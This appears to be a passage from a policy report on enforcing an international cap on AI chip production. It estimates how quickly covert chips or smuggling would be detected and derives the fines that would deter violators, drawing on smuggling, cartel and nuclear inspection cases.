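The discount depends on buyers knowing that the chips are undeclared. False paperwork can fool even a large company, as it did the seller in the Hsu case. Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo, according to The Wire China. Lenovo told the publication that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified their identity and paperwork. A covert chipmaker would have a similar reason to forge documents that make its chips look declared. Buyers who believed the documents would pay the full $30,000, and the threat of seizure would not reduce the seller's gain.

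Buyers who only suspect that some chips are covert would pay something in between. If they think one chip in ten on the market is undeclared and cannot tell which, then at a δ of 0.2 they will pay about $28,100 for any chip. A covert seller still makes about $18,100 per chip, and honest sellers lose nearly $1,900 on each of theirs. Honest sellers would therefore benefit from a public register where buyers could look up a chip's serial number. It would help deterrence only if inspectors could also seize chips from buyers who had not checked, because few buyers would have a reason to check if the rules let innocent buyers keep their chips.

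Knowing a chip's status also makes little difference to a buyer whom inspectors cannot reach. Chinese buyers know that B300 servers are banned and still pay five or six times the American price for them. Scarcity explains most of that premium, but American officials also have little power to seize a server once it is running in China. In another smuggling case, the defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, and the Department of Justice is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s that they had intended to export. If a cap's inspectors had no access to some countries, sellers would still have customers there who demand no discount for the risk of seizure.

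Delay after discovery also weakens the discount. The US government began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 over possible export control violations. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The investigation may find no crime, but if undeclared chips kept running during an inquiry that long, their holder would keep earning from them. In the example with no depreciation, covert production is a clear loss if the chips are seized promptly, but a delay of about 2.2 years between discovery and seizure would be enough to make it profitable.

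### Rents that jump

The formulas also assume that income falls smoothly, which it rarely does. In Zeoli's figures it fell by 45% between the first and second years but by only 17% between the second and third. Rents then rose, and in November 2026 the spot rent for a B200 was 28% higher than in May, while rents on 12-month contracts had risen 22% and on 24-month contracts 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. In the same month, contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 fell 10%, their first monthly fall, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

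An uneven income path by itself barely changes what an informed buyer would pay. With an r of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5, a covert H100 is worth about 47% of a legal one using Zeoli's six years of cash flow, and 46% if income instead declines smoothly at the same overall pace and also stops after six years. Inspectors are likely to find the chip within two years, so most of its value comes from early income, and what happens in year five has little effect on the price.

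If rents keep rising faster than the buyer's discount rate, r + δ is negative and the formula for a legal chip gives no meaningful price, so buyers must guess when the boom will end. A user whose chips earn more each year would also lose more from seizure than the first table implies, because more of the income is still to come.

Hidden chips might not benefit from every rise in rents. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents and builds computing capacity, responded to the November figures by saying that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still climbing steeply and that the falls were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower networks, according to 凤凰网. Musk has a commercial interest in high rents, but the distinction is plausible because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly. A firm hiding 100,000 chips in clusters of fewer than 5,000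 would need more than 20 sites and would be renting the chips out in the weaker part of the market.

### Why a state's gain follows a different schedule

A state that wants chips for military purposes may never rent them out. In November 2025, US authorities announced the arrest of four men accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment alleges that China's military sought the chips to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The allegation does not show how soon such chips would have produced anything useful.

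Suppose a state's weapons programme needs 100,000 chips for a year. If inspectors seize them after 11 months, the state may have little to show for its effort, but after 13 months it has what it wanted, and the result may outlast the chips. The state's gain in either case does not depend on how far chip rents have fallen, so rents are a poor guide to it. Depreciation still matters in one respect, because old chips give a state less of an advantage over a rival with newer ones.

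A state can also shorten the wait by using more chips, if the work can be spread across them. With a λ of 0.5, the chance of staying hidden for a full year is 61%. If the state doubles its chips and finishes in six months, the chance rises to 78%, assuming the larger project is no easier to find. A commercial user who doubles their chips earns twice as much each month but takes just as long to collect half of each chip's value.

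States can also buy covert chips. At a δ of 0.2, a commercial buyer who knows the risk would pay $11,250 for a covert chip, but a state that needs the chip for only six months and has no legal source might pay the full $30,000 or more. A seller who finds such a customer keeps the whole margin, even though both sides know that inspectors may come.

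## Estimating how long discovery would take

The example prices for covert chips assumed, for illustration, a detection rate (λ) of 0.5, or an average of two years to discovery. A better estimate has to start from the points at which somebody could notice extra chips. Cases of chip smuggling, price-fixing and secret nuclear work give some idea of how long people take to notice in practice.

### Before the chips leave the factory

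The first sign of covert production could come years before the first chip. A company or state that wanted a new plant would have to order machines for it, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Plants also take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* include watching for new plants and controlling the machines and materials that go into them.

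Intelligence agencies have long monitored purchases of nuclear equipment for the same reason, but purchase records don't always give an early warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006, supposedly to shield radiotherapy rooms, while the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, noted the discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor, but by then the building no longer existed.

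A declared plant may not need new machines to exceed its quota, but its chips still need high-bandwidth memory. A B200 has eight stacks, so 100,000 of them would use 800,000 stacks. Only three companies supply these stacks in quantity. If inspectors compared memory deliveries with declared chip output every month, they could find a gap within weeks, possibly before anyone had assembled the extra chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that setting up a system to track materials and components would take one to three years. They are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Memory stacks look more suitable, since most of them end up in AI chips.

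Inspectors inside the plant could notice extra wafers during processing, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart propose human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They think determined governments could set all this up in less than a year, which doesn't include the time an inspector would then need to find anything.

The count would have to be precise. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 100,000 chips need roughly 2,000 wafers if most of the chips work. TSMC's largest plants each process over 100,000 wafers a month, so the whole covert batch is less than a day's output for one of them. Inspectors would need a record of each wafer and the chips on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the few companies able to make cutting-edge chips can see much of their customers'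 designs. With the same access, inspectors could tell which wafers carry AI chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier job monitoring each other's missile factories than inspectors would have monitoring AI chip plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes teams of 30 monitors who lived near the sites and checked what left through a few permitted exits, without going inside. They could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. AI chips are so small that exit checks would achieve much less without a count inside the plant.

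Inspectors have another chance to discover covert production at packaging, a few weeks after the wafers are finished. They can compare the numbers of logic dies and memory stacks that arrived with the number of finished chips that left. Finding a mismatch at this stage would be especially valuable to an enforcer because the maker would not yet have earned anything from the chips.

### After the chips leave

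Covert chips could be discovered on the market as soon as the first ones are sold, probably within weeks or months of packaging. A laboratory can buy a chip, open it and work out which company made it. A serial-number register would make this quicker, although Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined forger could fake basic serial numbers.

Journalists have been quite good at finding the market for smuggled Nvidia chips. In July 2024, 21 months after the United States first restricted such chips, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors in China were selling them, and it had spoken to 25 of those distributors. The New York Times found a similar number the following month. Sellers are fairly easy to find because they want customers to find them. But neither newspaper could say how many chips the dealers had sold in total. An enforcer would also need to trace the chips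 back to whoever broke the rules. A company or state that keeps its covert chips for its own use does not need to advertise.

Data centres are usually the last place where covert chips can be discovered, months after production, although satellites may photograph the building before the chips arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An image classifier they cite recognised every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The most useful sign is a cooling system too large for an ordinary building. If the operator tries to conceal the site, however, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal.

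Finding a data centre also does not show that its chips are undeclared, so inspectors would still have to go and count them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves, because the supply chain has few companies and because many scattered data centres can increasingly work as one.

Hidden chip plants should be easier to find than hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a secret plant might become feasible if AI developers come to need fewer or less advanced chips. But a small data centre would then also be enough for a violation. Because the plant would still be larger and more complicated, searches for data centres would fail before searches for plants did.

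Insiders may reveal a violation at any point from the first planning meeting to years after the last sale, or they may never reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six possible layers of verification for large AI data centres. These three need the least new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

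A simple calculation made for this report shows how much the number of accomplices matters. If 200 people know about a scheme and each has a 0.2% chance per year of revealing it, λ is about 0.4 and the average lag is two and a half years. With 20 people, the lag is 25 years. This assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic because colleagues may share the same loyalty or fear of punishment.

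### From an inspection schedule to an average lag

Inspections are the one route whose timing the parties to an agreement can choose. Suppose inspectors visit every T years and each visit has a probability p of finding the violation. If production starts at a random moment between two visits, the first visit comes T/2 years later on average. Inspectors need 1/p visits on average, so another 1/p − 1 intervals pass after the first one. The average lag is

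T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

| Visits | Chance of finding it per visit | Average lag | Still hidden after 1 year | Still hidden after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 0.5 | 0.4 years | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Quarterly | 0.25 | 0.9 years | 32% | 3% |
| Annual | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 50% | 13% |
| Annual | 0.25 | 3.5 years | 75% | 42% |

The two middle rows correspond to λ values of about 1.1 and 0.7. In the earlier example with informed buyers and seizure alone, covert production was unprofitable if the average lag was at most 20 months, at a depreciation rate (δ) of 0.2. Quarterly visits with a p of 0.25 easily meet that limit, and annual visits with a p of 0.5 barely meet it. Neither schedule is fast enough at a δ of 0.6, where the limit was between eight and nine months.

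The T/2 in the formula is optimistic if the dates of the visits are predictable. It is safer to allow a full interval before the first visit, which makes the average lag T/p, or one year and two years for the same two schedules. Visits at random times give the same average, but nobody can plan around them. Nuclear inspectors have used both short notice and random selection.

Other routes to discovery shorten the lag further. If they work independently, their detection rates add. Annual inspections with a λ of 0.7 and insiders with a λ of 0.4 give a combined rate of 1.1, which cuts the average lag from about a year and a half to about 11 months. But the routes may not be independent. For example, auditors who reconcile memory deliveries using the plant's own records could miss the same things the plant's inspectors missed.

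The hardest number to obtain is p, which nobody has measured for a chip plant. The parties could estimate it by planting discrepancies in a plant's records and counting how many the inspectors find, but they would need many trials. If inspectors found 5 out of 20, the best estimate of p would be 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.49. With quarterly visits, the average lag could then be from under five months to nearly three years.

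### Violations that nobody finds

The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding a violation, but a violation that escapes one inspection may escape the next for the same reason. Some violations may have no chance of being discovered, in which case the average lag over all violations is infinite. Inspectors would probably report the average lag for only the violations they found, which could be very short even if others were never discovered.

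Suppose one system eventually finds every violation, with a λ of 0.5 per year, while another finds 70% of them with a λ of 1 per year and never finds the rest. The average lag among discovered cases is two years in the first system and one year in the second. But after three years, the first has found 78% of all violations and the second 67%. After five years, the figures are 92% and 70%. If violators could still be punished after three years, it would be a mistake to choose the second system for its shorter average lag.

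A better summary is the share of all violations found by each date. If q is the share that inspectors can ever find, then the share found within t years is

q × (1 − e^(−λt)).

A penalty calculation needs both numbers, because q limits how likely the penalty is and λ affects how long the violator waits for it.

The average lag across a mixture of violations can mislead even when every violation has some chance of discovery. Suppose inspectors visit quarterly, and each visit has a 0.5 chance of finding a given violation for four-fifths of violations and a 0.02 chance for the rest. The average lag is under five months for the easy violations and more than 12 years for the hard ones. The overall average is 2.8 years, which is not typical of either group.

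### How many chips have escaped notice

Chip smuggling into China gives the best evidence of how much a control system misses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted by the end of 2025. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, some of the chips may never have reached China, and other shipments have presumably gone unnoticed. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

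Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first takes the known cases, discounts the doubtful ones, and divides by the share of smuggling that Epoch AI believes has been discovered, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives 700,000. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst was 452,000. The rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Epoch AI's dealer model and the ChinaTalk estimate both build on the same work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists the secrecy of smuggling as one of two main reasons why nobody can give a narrow range for China's total computing power.

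The share discovered so far is the weakest input. Epoch AI puts it at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It based the 25% partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The figure is therefore an informed assumption about chips rather than a measurement.

Still, the assumption allows a rough estimate of λ, which is original to this report. Epoch AI's yearly figures imply that the average smuggled chip had been in China for about a year when the study appeared in April 2026. If a quarter of the chips had been discovered by then, λ is a little under 0.3 and the average lag is between three and four years. If only 10% had been discovered, λ is about 0.1 and the lag is about ten years. If 80% had been discovered, the lag is about eight months.

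Discovery is less steady than even these figures suggest. Two cases, involving Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions, and the rest of the list totals about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Catching one large repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments at once, so the share discovered may stay low for a long time and then jump.

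A production cap might do better than export controls have, because inspectors would be watching a few plants instead of thousands of buyers. The chips in the smuggling cases left their factories legally, and the violations began later in the supply chain. But the smugglers were mostly private dealers, and a state that organised covert production could give its plants more protection than any dealer has.

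Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an agreement under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that both sides act competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the result as a system that can locate 98.5% of existing chips.

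The interval runs from about 20,000 to 280,000 chips when applied to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so the running example of 100,000 undeclared chips lies well inside it. The comparison is limited because the AI Futures Project asks about chips that a state sets aside before an agreement starts, when nobody is inspecting yet. Production under a working cap should be harder to hide. The group also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The word "unambiguous" in the estimate is important because the United States might well suspect something much earlier, and would then have to decide whether suspicion is enough to act on.

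Ownership records are incomplete enough that a hidden stock of roughly this size could go unnoticed. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Most of those probably belong to small companies that aren't hiding them. Under a cap, though, inspectors would struggle to pick out undeclared chips among a million ordinary ones that were already unaccounted for, so an inventory at the start of the agreement would speed up every later discovery.

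### Four violations with known dates

The four real cases below show how long discovery took when nobody set the schedule in advance. Two involve AI chips. The other two are the DRAM cartel, a price-fixing agreement among makers of ordinary computer memory, and Natanz, the site of Iran's main uranium enrichment plant.

| Case | Start | Discovery | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers allegedly diverted to China | 2024 or early 2025 | Hold on shipments, then indictment by April 2026 | None by April 2026 |
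| TSMC-made dies in Huawei AI chips | Probably 2023 | October 2024 | None announced by April 2025 |
| DRAM cartel | July 1998 | June 2002 | September 2004 (US), May 2010 (EU) |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | December 2006 |

The Super Micro case is close in size to the running example. Prosecutors accuse employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. About $510 million worth allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. At that rate, a scheme could move $2.5 billion worth in ten months, which is shorter than the average lag under quarterly inspections with a p of 0.25.

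The discovery of the alleged Super Micro diversion has no single date. The US Commerce Department put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the company allegedly passing them on, and according to Epoch AI, a long time passed before the indictment made the allegations public. Officials evidently suspected something well before outsiders knew. Anyone writing the rules for a cap would have to specify which date counts, because the lag to first suspicion can be much shorter than the lag to a public accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest shortening the gap between suspicion and accusation by treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

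The TSMC dies came to light through a product on the market. The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made, apparently for another customer. The date when production began is not public, so the lag of one to two years is approximate. TSMC, which would be central to any future cap, says it did not know where the dies were going. Inspectors who checked only whether the plant's records were honest might therefore have found nothing wrong.

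The European Commission dated the DRAM cartel from July 1998 to June 2002, when the US investigation became public. Micron, one of the members, cooperated in return for immunity. The members had kept their agreement secret for four years, although several large companies and many of their sales staff took part.

An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, about two years after construction started, and Western intelligence agencies had reportedly known of it for some time. IAEA inspectors were already visiting Iran's declared nuclear sites at the time. Iran argued that it did not yet have to report the plant, because the rules it had accepted required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A cap that required countries to report a chip plant when construction begins would rule out this argument and make an unreported plant a violation years earlier.

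Routine inspection uncovered none of the four cases. This is weak evidence of how well inspection would work under a cap, because no inspector was responsible for counting output at any of these places. The cases do suggest that an agreement shouldn't rely on inspectors alone, since laboratories, accomplices and exiles revealed what official systems were not designed to detect.

### What the discovered cases leave out

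The average lag in the table is a little over two years, which probably underestimates 1/λ because the table can only include violations that somebody discovered.

One source of bias is that violations can end without discovery. A cartel may collapse quietly, and covert chips may wear out or end up as scrap. Suppose this happens at a rate κ a year. If λ and κ are both constant, the average lag among discovered cases is

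1 / (λ + κ),

which is shorter than 1/λ. With both rates at 0.15, discovered cases have an average lag of 3.3 years. The true detection rate would imply 6.7 years, and half of all violations would never come to light.

The rules are recent, which creates a further bias. US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so no discovered violation can yet have a lag of much more than four years. For a group of violations that all started four years ago, the average lag among those discovered so far would be 1.4 years if λ is 0.5 and 1.9 years if λ is 0.1. These averages are close, but investigators would have found 86% of the violations at the higher rate and only 33% at the lower. The short lags of the two chip cases in the table are therefore compatible with a very low detection rate.

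Economists who study cartels have faced this problem for decades. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the lifetimes of cartels that US authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988 to estimate the chance of getting caught in a given year. Assuming that cartels form and end at steady rates, they put it at 13% to 17% at most. This is an upper limit because the sample excludes cartels that were never caught. The corresponding upper limit on λ is 0.14 to 0.19, so the average lag would be at least five to seven years.

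Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, built a model with separate rates for collapse and discovery. If every cartel faces the same rates, the lifetimes of discovered cartels are a fair sample of all cartel lifetimes. If cartels differ, the discovered ones may be unusually short-lived or long-lived, depending on what makes them differ, and we can't tell which from their lifetimes alone.

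In *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, Ormosi (2014) adapted a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, rather than relying on how long cartels last. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If few animals in the second group are marked, the population must be large. Ormosi treated repeated convictions of the same firms much like repeated catches of the same animals, and concluded that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels.

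Epoch AI's two lists of smuggling cases allow a crude version of the same exercise, which is again this report's own calculation. The list of diversions contains about 282,000 H100-equivalents and the list of resales about 53,000, with about 9,000 appearing on both. If the lists were independent samples, the total would be 282,000 × 53,000 / 9,000, or roughly 1.6 million. However, the largest entry on the resale list, 44,000 H100-equivalents that the Financial Times traced in 2025, may include Super Micro servers that are also on the diversion list. If all of them are, the diversion list contains every chip on the resale list, and the estimated total falls to 282,000, with no hidden smuggling. The total could therefore be anywhere from 282,000 to 1.6 million, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's own interval. Much of that agreement must be luck, and the lists aren't independent, because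 some press reports described both ends of the same deal.

### A range for the detection rate

The rates from these sources differ widely, mainly depending on whether someone has the job of looking. Cartel and smuggling cases, where investigators mostly waited for a tip or a mistake, suggest a λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The inspection examples give 0.7 to 1.1, but they rely on values of p that nobody has tested.

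A range from 0.15 to 1 seems reasonable for penalty calculations. The upper end suits declared plants with frequent inspections and a working count of wafers, memory and finished chips. The lower end suits a state that limits inspectors' access, or chips that have already left the plant. The 0.5 used in the earlier examples would require inspections to work clearly better than efforts to detect smuggling have so far, though not perfectly. There is no evidence from which to estimate the share of violations that inspectors can never find, so it would be risky to rely on a penalty that deters only if that share is zero.

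## Calculating the penalty that deters

If the detection rate (λ) is between 0.15 and 1, covert chips would stay hidden for an average of one to almost seven years. Becker's one-period rule does not account for this delay, so the expected-penalty condition discounts the penalty back to the date of the violation. The simplest case is the seller in the running example, who immediately gains G = $20,000 on each undeclared chip.

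### A fine paid on discovery

Suppose that inspectors will certainly find the violation some day, that λ is constant, and that the seller pays a fine F on the day of discovery. For discovery to come at time t, the violation has to stay hidden until then, which has probability e^(−λt), and inspectors then have to find it, which happens at rate λ. A seller with discount rate r values a fine paid at time t at F × e^(−rt) today. Multiplying these terms and adding up over all future dates gives the expected cost of the fine,

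F × λ / (λ + r).

The fine deters if this is at least as large as G, so

F ≥ G × (1 + r/λ).

The average detection lag is 1/λ, so the required fine F equals the gain plus simple interest at rate r over that lag. If r is 0.1 and the average lag is two years, the fine is 1.2 times the gain, or $24,000 a chip. This includes any profits the seller has to hand over, so the seller pays only $4,000 a chip beyond disgorgement.

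Putting a yearly probability into Becker's rule gives a fine that is much too high, because the risk of discovery continues after the first year until the seller is caught. With a λ of 0.5, the chance of discovery in the first year is 39%, so the fine would be $20,000 divided by 0.39, or about $51,000.

### Late payment and time limits

The seller may not have to pay on the day of discovery. If the enforcement lag is L years, the seller discounts the fine by a further factor of e^(−rL), so the fine has to be e^(rL) times larger. With a three-year lag, the fine in the example rises from $24,000 to $32,400.

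Some discoveries may come too late for any punishment, because a legal time limit has expired or the firm no longer exists. The enforcement horizon, H, is the number of years after the violation within which a discovery can still lead to a penalty. Counting only those discoveries multiplies the expected cost of the fine by 1 − e^(−(λ+r)H). The full condition is then

F ≥ G(λ + r)e^(rL) / [λ(1 − e^(−(λ+r)H))].

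This formula is original to this report but uses only standard discounting. The ratio (λ + r)/λ makes up for the wait until discovery, and e^(rL) makes up for the wait between discovery and payment. The term 1 − e^(−(λ+r)H) is between 0 and 1, so dividing by it raises the fine to make up for discoveries that come after the horizon, H. If H is five years, the fine in the example is $34,100 a chip, or $3.4 billion for the batch of 100,000.

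The next table adds the terms one at a time for three cases.

| Case | Paid on discovery | With L = 3 | With L = 3 and H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, r = 0.1 | $24,000 | $32,400 | $34,100 |
| λ = 0.1, r = 0.1 | $40,000 | $54,000 | $85,400 |
| λ = 0.5, r = 0.3 | $32,000 | $78,700 | $80,200 |

Delay alone raises the required fine only modestly if discovery is certain and the seller is patient. In the first row, the seller waits five years on average before paying, yet without a horizon the fine needs to be just 1.6 times the gain. In the second row, 61% of violations would still be hidden after five years, and the horizon adds more than $31,000 to the fine. In the third row, nearly all discoveries come in time, but the seller is so impatient that a fine several years away does little to deter them.

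Extending the horizon therefore helps most when detection is slow. If λ and r are both 0.1, extending H from five years to ten would lower the fine from $85,400 to $62,400. If λ is 0.5, the same extension would lower the fine by less than $2,000.

Listokin's economic case for time limits, in *Efficient Time Bars?* (2002), is that potential criminals discount the future more than society does, so punishing them after a long lag deters little but may still cost society a great deal. This argument is strongest for prison, which is expensive. A fine costs much less to impose, so the argument gives little reason to let a chipmaker off after five years. In *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* (2007), Listokin proposes keeping the discounted value of punishment constant, so the nominal punishment would grow with the lag. Charging interest on a fine from the date of the violation would have a similar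 effect.

The table below gives the required fine per chip for a wider range of detection and discount rates, again with an L of three years and an H of five.

| λ (average lag) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 years) | $66,100 | $85,400 | $109,900 | $227,600 |
| 0.15 (6.7 years) | $49,000 | $63,100 | $80,800 | $165,000 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | $27,300 | $34,100 | $42,400 | $80,200 |
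| 1 (1 year) | $24,500 | $29,800 | $36,200 | $64,000 |

All but three of these fines are higher than the chip's $30,000 sale price. By comparison, Bosch's penalty for its illegal exports to Huawei was half the value of the sales. At the same ratio, the chip seller would pay $15,000, which is less than the profit.

### When inspectors also seize the chips

The threat of seizure reduces the gain for a seller with informed buyers, or for a maker who keeps its chips, so the fine only has to outweigh the remaining gain. The next table uses the same $30,000 legal price and $10,000 production cost as before, with an r of 0.1, an L of three years and an H of five for the fine. It assumes that inspectors can seize undeclared chips immediately, however old the violation is.

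| δ | Gain left at λ = 0.5 | Fine needed | Gain left at λ = 0.1 | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | $5,000 | $21,400 |
| 0.2 | $1,250 | $2,100 | $12,500 | $53,400 |
| 0.6 | $7,500 | $12,800 | $16,250 | $69,400 |

Without seizure, the fine would be $34,100 at the higher detection rate and $85,400 at the lower one. Seizure replaces most of the fine if discovery is quick and the chips hold their value. It replaces much less if discovery is slow, because most chips have already earned a large part of their income by the time inspectors reach them.

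Adopting the small fines in the table would be risky. If buyers believe forged papers and pay the full price, the seller gains $20,000 whatever happens to the chips later, so only the full $34,100 fine deters. A three-year wait between discovery and seizure would also raise the fine needed from $2,100 to $21,100, at a δ of 0.2 and a λ of 0.5. It seems safer to set the fine as if there were no seizure, at least for sellers.

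### A plant that keeps producing

A plant that keeps making undeclared chips has more to lose from discovery than a seller with a single batch, because the plant would lose its future income as well as pay a fine. *Time and Punishment* (Davis 1988) models such offenders, who choose how often to break the law knowing that more frequent offences shorten the time until discovery.

Much of the later work on this model concerns fishing. Akpalu (2008), in *Fishing regulations, individual discount rate, and fisherman behaviour in a developing country*, applied it to small-scale fishing in Ghana. Abusin, Hassan and Hertzler, in *Natural resource modelling*, restate it for fishers whose nets have an illegally small mesh, which catches immature fish. The fisher earns extra profit until caught, then pays a fine and fishes legally from then on. If g is the yearly profit from cheating, over and above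 legal profit, the value of cheating is

(g − λF) / (r + λ).

In each year of cheating the offender earns g and runs a risk λ of having to pay F. The income stops at discovery, so the offender discounts it at r + λ instead of r. Cheating doesn't pay if

F ≥ g / λ.

The discount rate does not appear in this condition because a continuing offender receives the gain and risks the fine together each year. A seller receives the whole gain first and faces the fine later, so impatience makes cheating more attractive. The discount rate r matters again if the fine is paid L years after discovery, because the fine then has to be e^(rL) times larger.

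Suppose a plant makes 100,000 undeclared chips every year, for a yearly gain of $2 billion. With a λ of 0.5, a fine of $4 billion is just enough to deter it, which equals what the plant would earn on average before discovery. A three-year enforcement lag raises the required fine to $5.4 billion at an r of 0.1. The enforcement horizon hardly matters here, because a plant still producing when inspectors arrive always has recent violations.

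*Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer et al., 2013) reaches the same rule for price-fixing. If authorities have a 15% chance of discovering a cartel each year, a fine of 6.67 times the yearly extra profit deters even in the hardest case. That multiple applies to one year's profit, not to the total gain from a single batch of chips. With the same chance of discovery and an r of 0.1, a fine paid on discovery would need to be only about 1.6 times that total gain.

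Allain and colleagues treat very patient cartel members as the hardest firms to deter, whereas a very patient chip seller is the easiest to deter. Patient cartel members value their future shared profits, so they are less tempted to undercut one another and break up the cartel. This doesn't apply to a company that makes covert chips by itself, because it has no partners to undercut.

Allain and colleagues' rule also assumes that firms pay the fine in the period of discovery. One cartel in their sample, among makers of DRAM memory, received its European fine almost eight years after discovery. At an r of 0.1, a fine that late has to be about 2.2 times as large to deter. They conclude that most of the recent European fines were high enough to deter, but allowing for the delay would make that conclusion less secure.

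If inspectors discover violations very quickly, the fine for a continuing offence can be less than one year's gain. *Optimal enforcement of competition law* (Motchenkova, 2005) describes a 1991 model by the economist Leung in which the best fine need not exceed the harm from the crime, and a fine set by Becker's multiple is too high. With a λ of 2, inspectors would discover the chip plant after six months on average, and a fine of $1 billion would be enough to deter it if the plant paid at once.

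Allain and colleagues mention that overly heavy fines can cause bankruptcies, punish disproportionately and increase the risk of convicting the innocent. Under a production cap, a plant operator who feared an enormous fine for a counting error might deliberately produce less than the quota.

#### A fine per plant or per chip

The $4 billion fine is the same whether the plant has made 10,000 undeclared chips or a million. It deters a firm from starting production, but it may not persuade one already producing to stop. A plant that stops could still be fined, because inspectors could discover its past production from old records. If further production does not raise the chance of discovery, the plant can continue without increasing its expected fine.

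A fine per chip avoids this problem because every extra chip raises the total fine. The seller's condition applies unchanged to each chip, because the average wait until inspectors find the plant is the same whenever the plant made the chip. With a λ of 0.5, an r of 0.1, an L of three years and an H of five, the fine is again $34,100 a chip. Whoever sets the fine doesn't need to know how many batches the firm planned. But inspectors must establish how many chips the plant made, which may be hard if it kept no honest records.

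#### How much a cheater would produce

Abusin and colleagues find that a higher discount rate leads to more frequent violations. This is consistent with the condition F ≥ g/λ, where the discount rate r has no effect, because that condition only determines whether cheating is profitable at all. If it is, the offender must also choose how much to cheat. Cheating more brings profit sooner but also leads to earlier discovery, and an impatient offender cares less about losing future profit.

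For example, suppose there is no fine and λ is proportional to output, at 0.25 for 50,000 chips a year and 0.5 for 100,000. A firm with an r of 0.1 would value the larger operation 17% more than the smaller one, and a firm with an r of 0.3 would value it 38% more. So impatient firms would tend towards larger and riskier schemes.

Anyone who uses the fisheries formulas should check that they treat the fine as a one-off payment. Abusin and colleagues divide the fine by the discount rate in their main equation, as if the fisher paid it every year. At a rate of 0.1, this makes the fine ten times too large. *Dynamic deterrence analysis of factors affecting the management of Sudan Fishery* (Abusin, 2012) handles the fine correctly.

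### Faster detection compared with larger fines

Davis concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters offenders more reliably than a comparable rise in punishment, whatever their attitude to risk. The formula for a continuing plant suggests why. A larger fine only reduces g − λF, while faster detection reduces g − λF and also shortens the time the plant has to earn anything.

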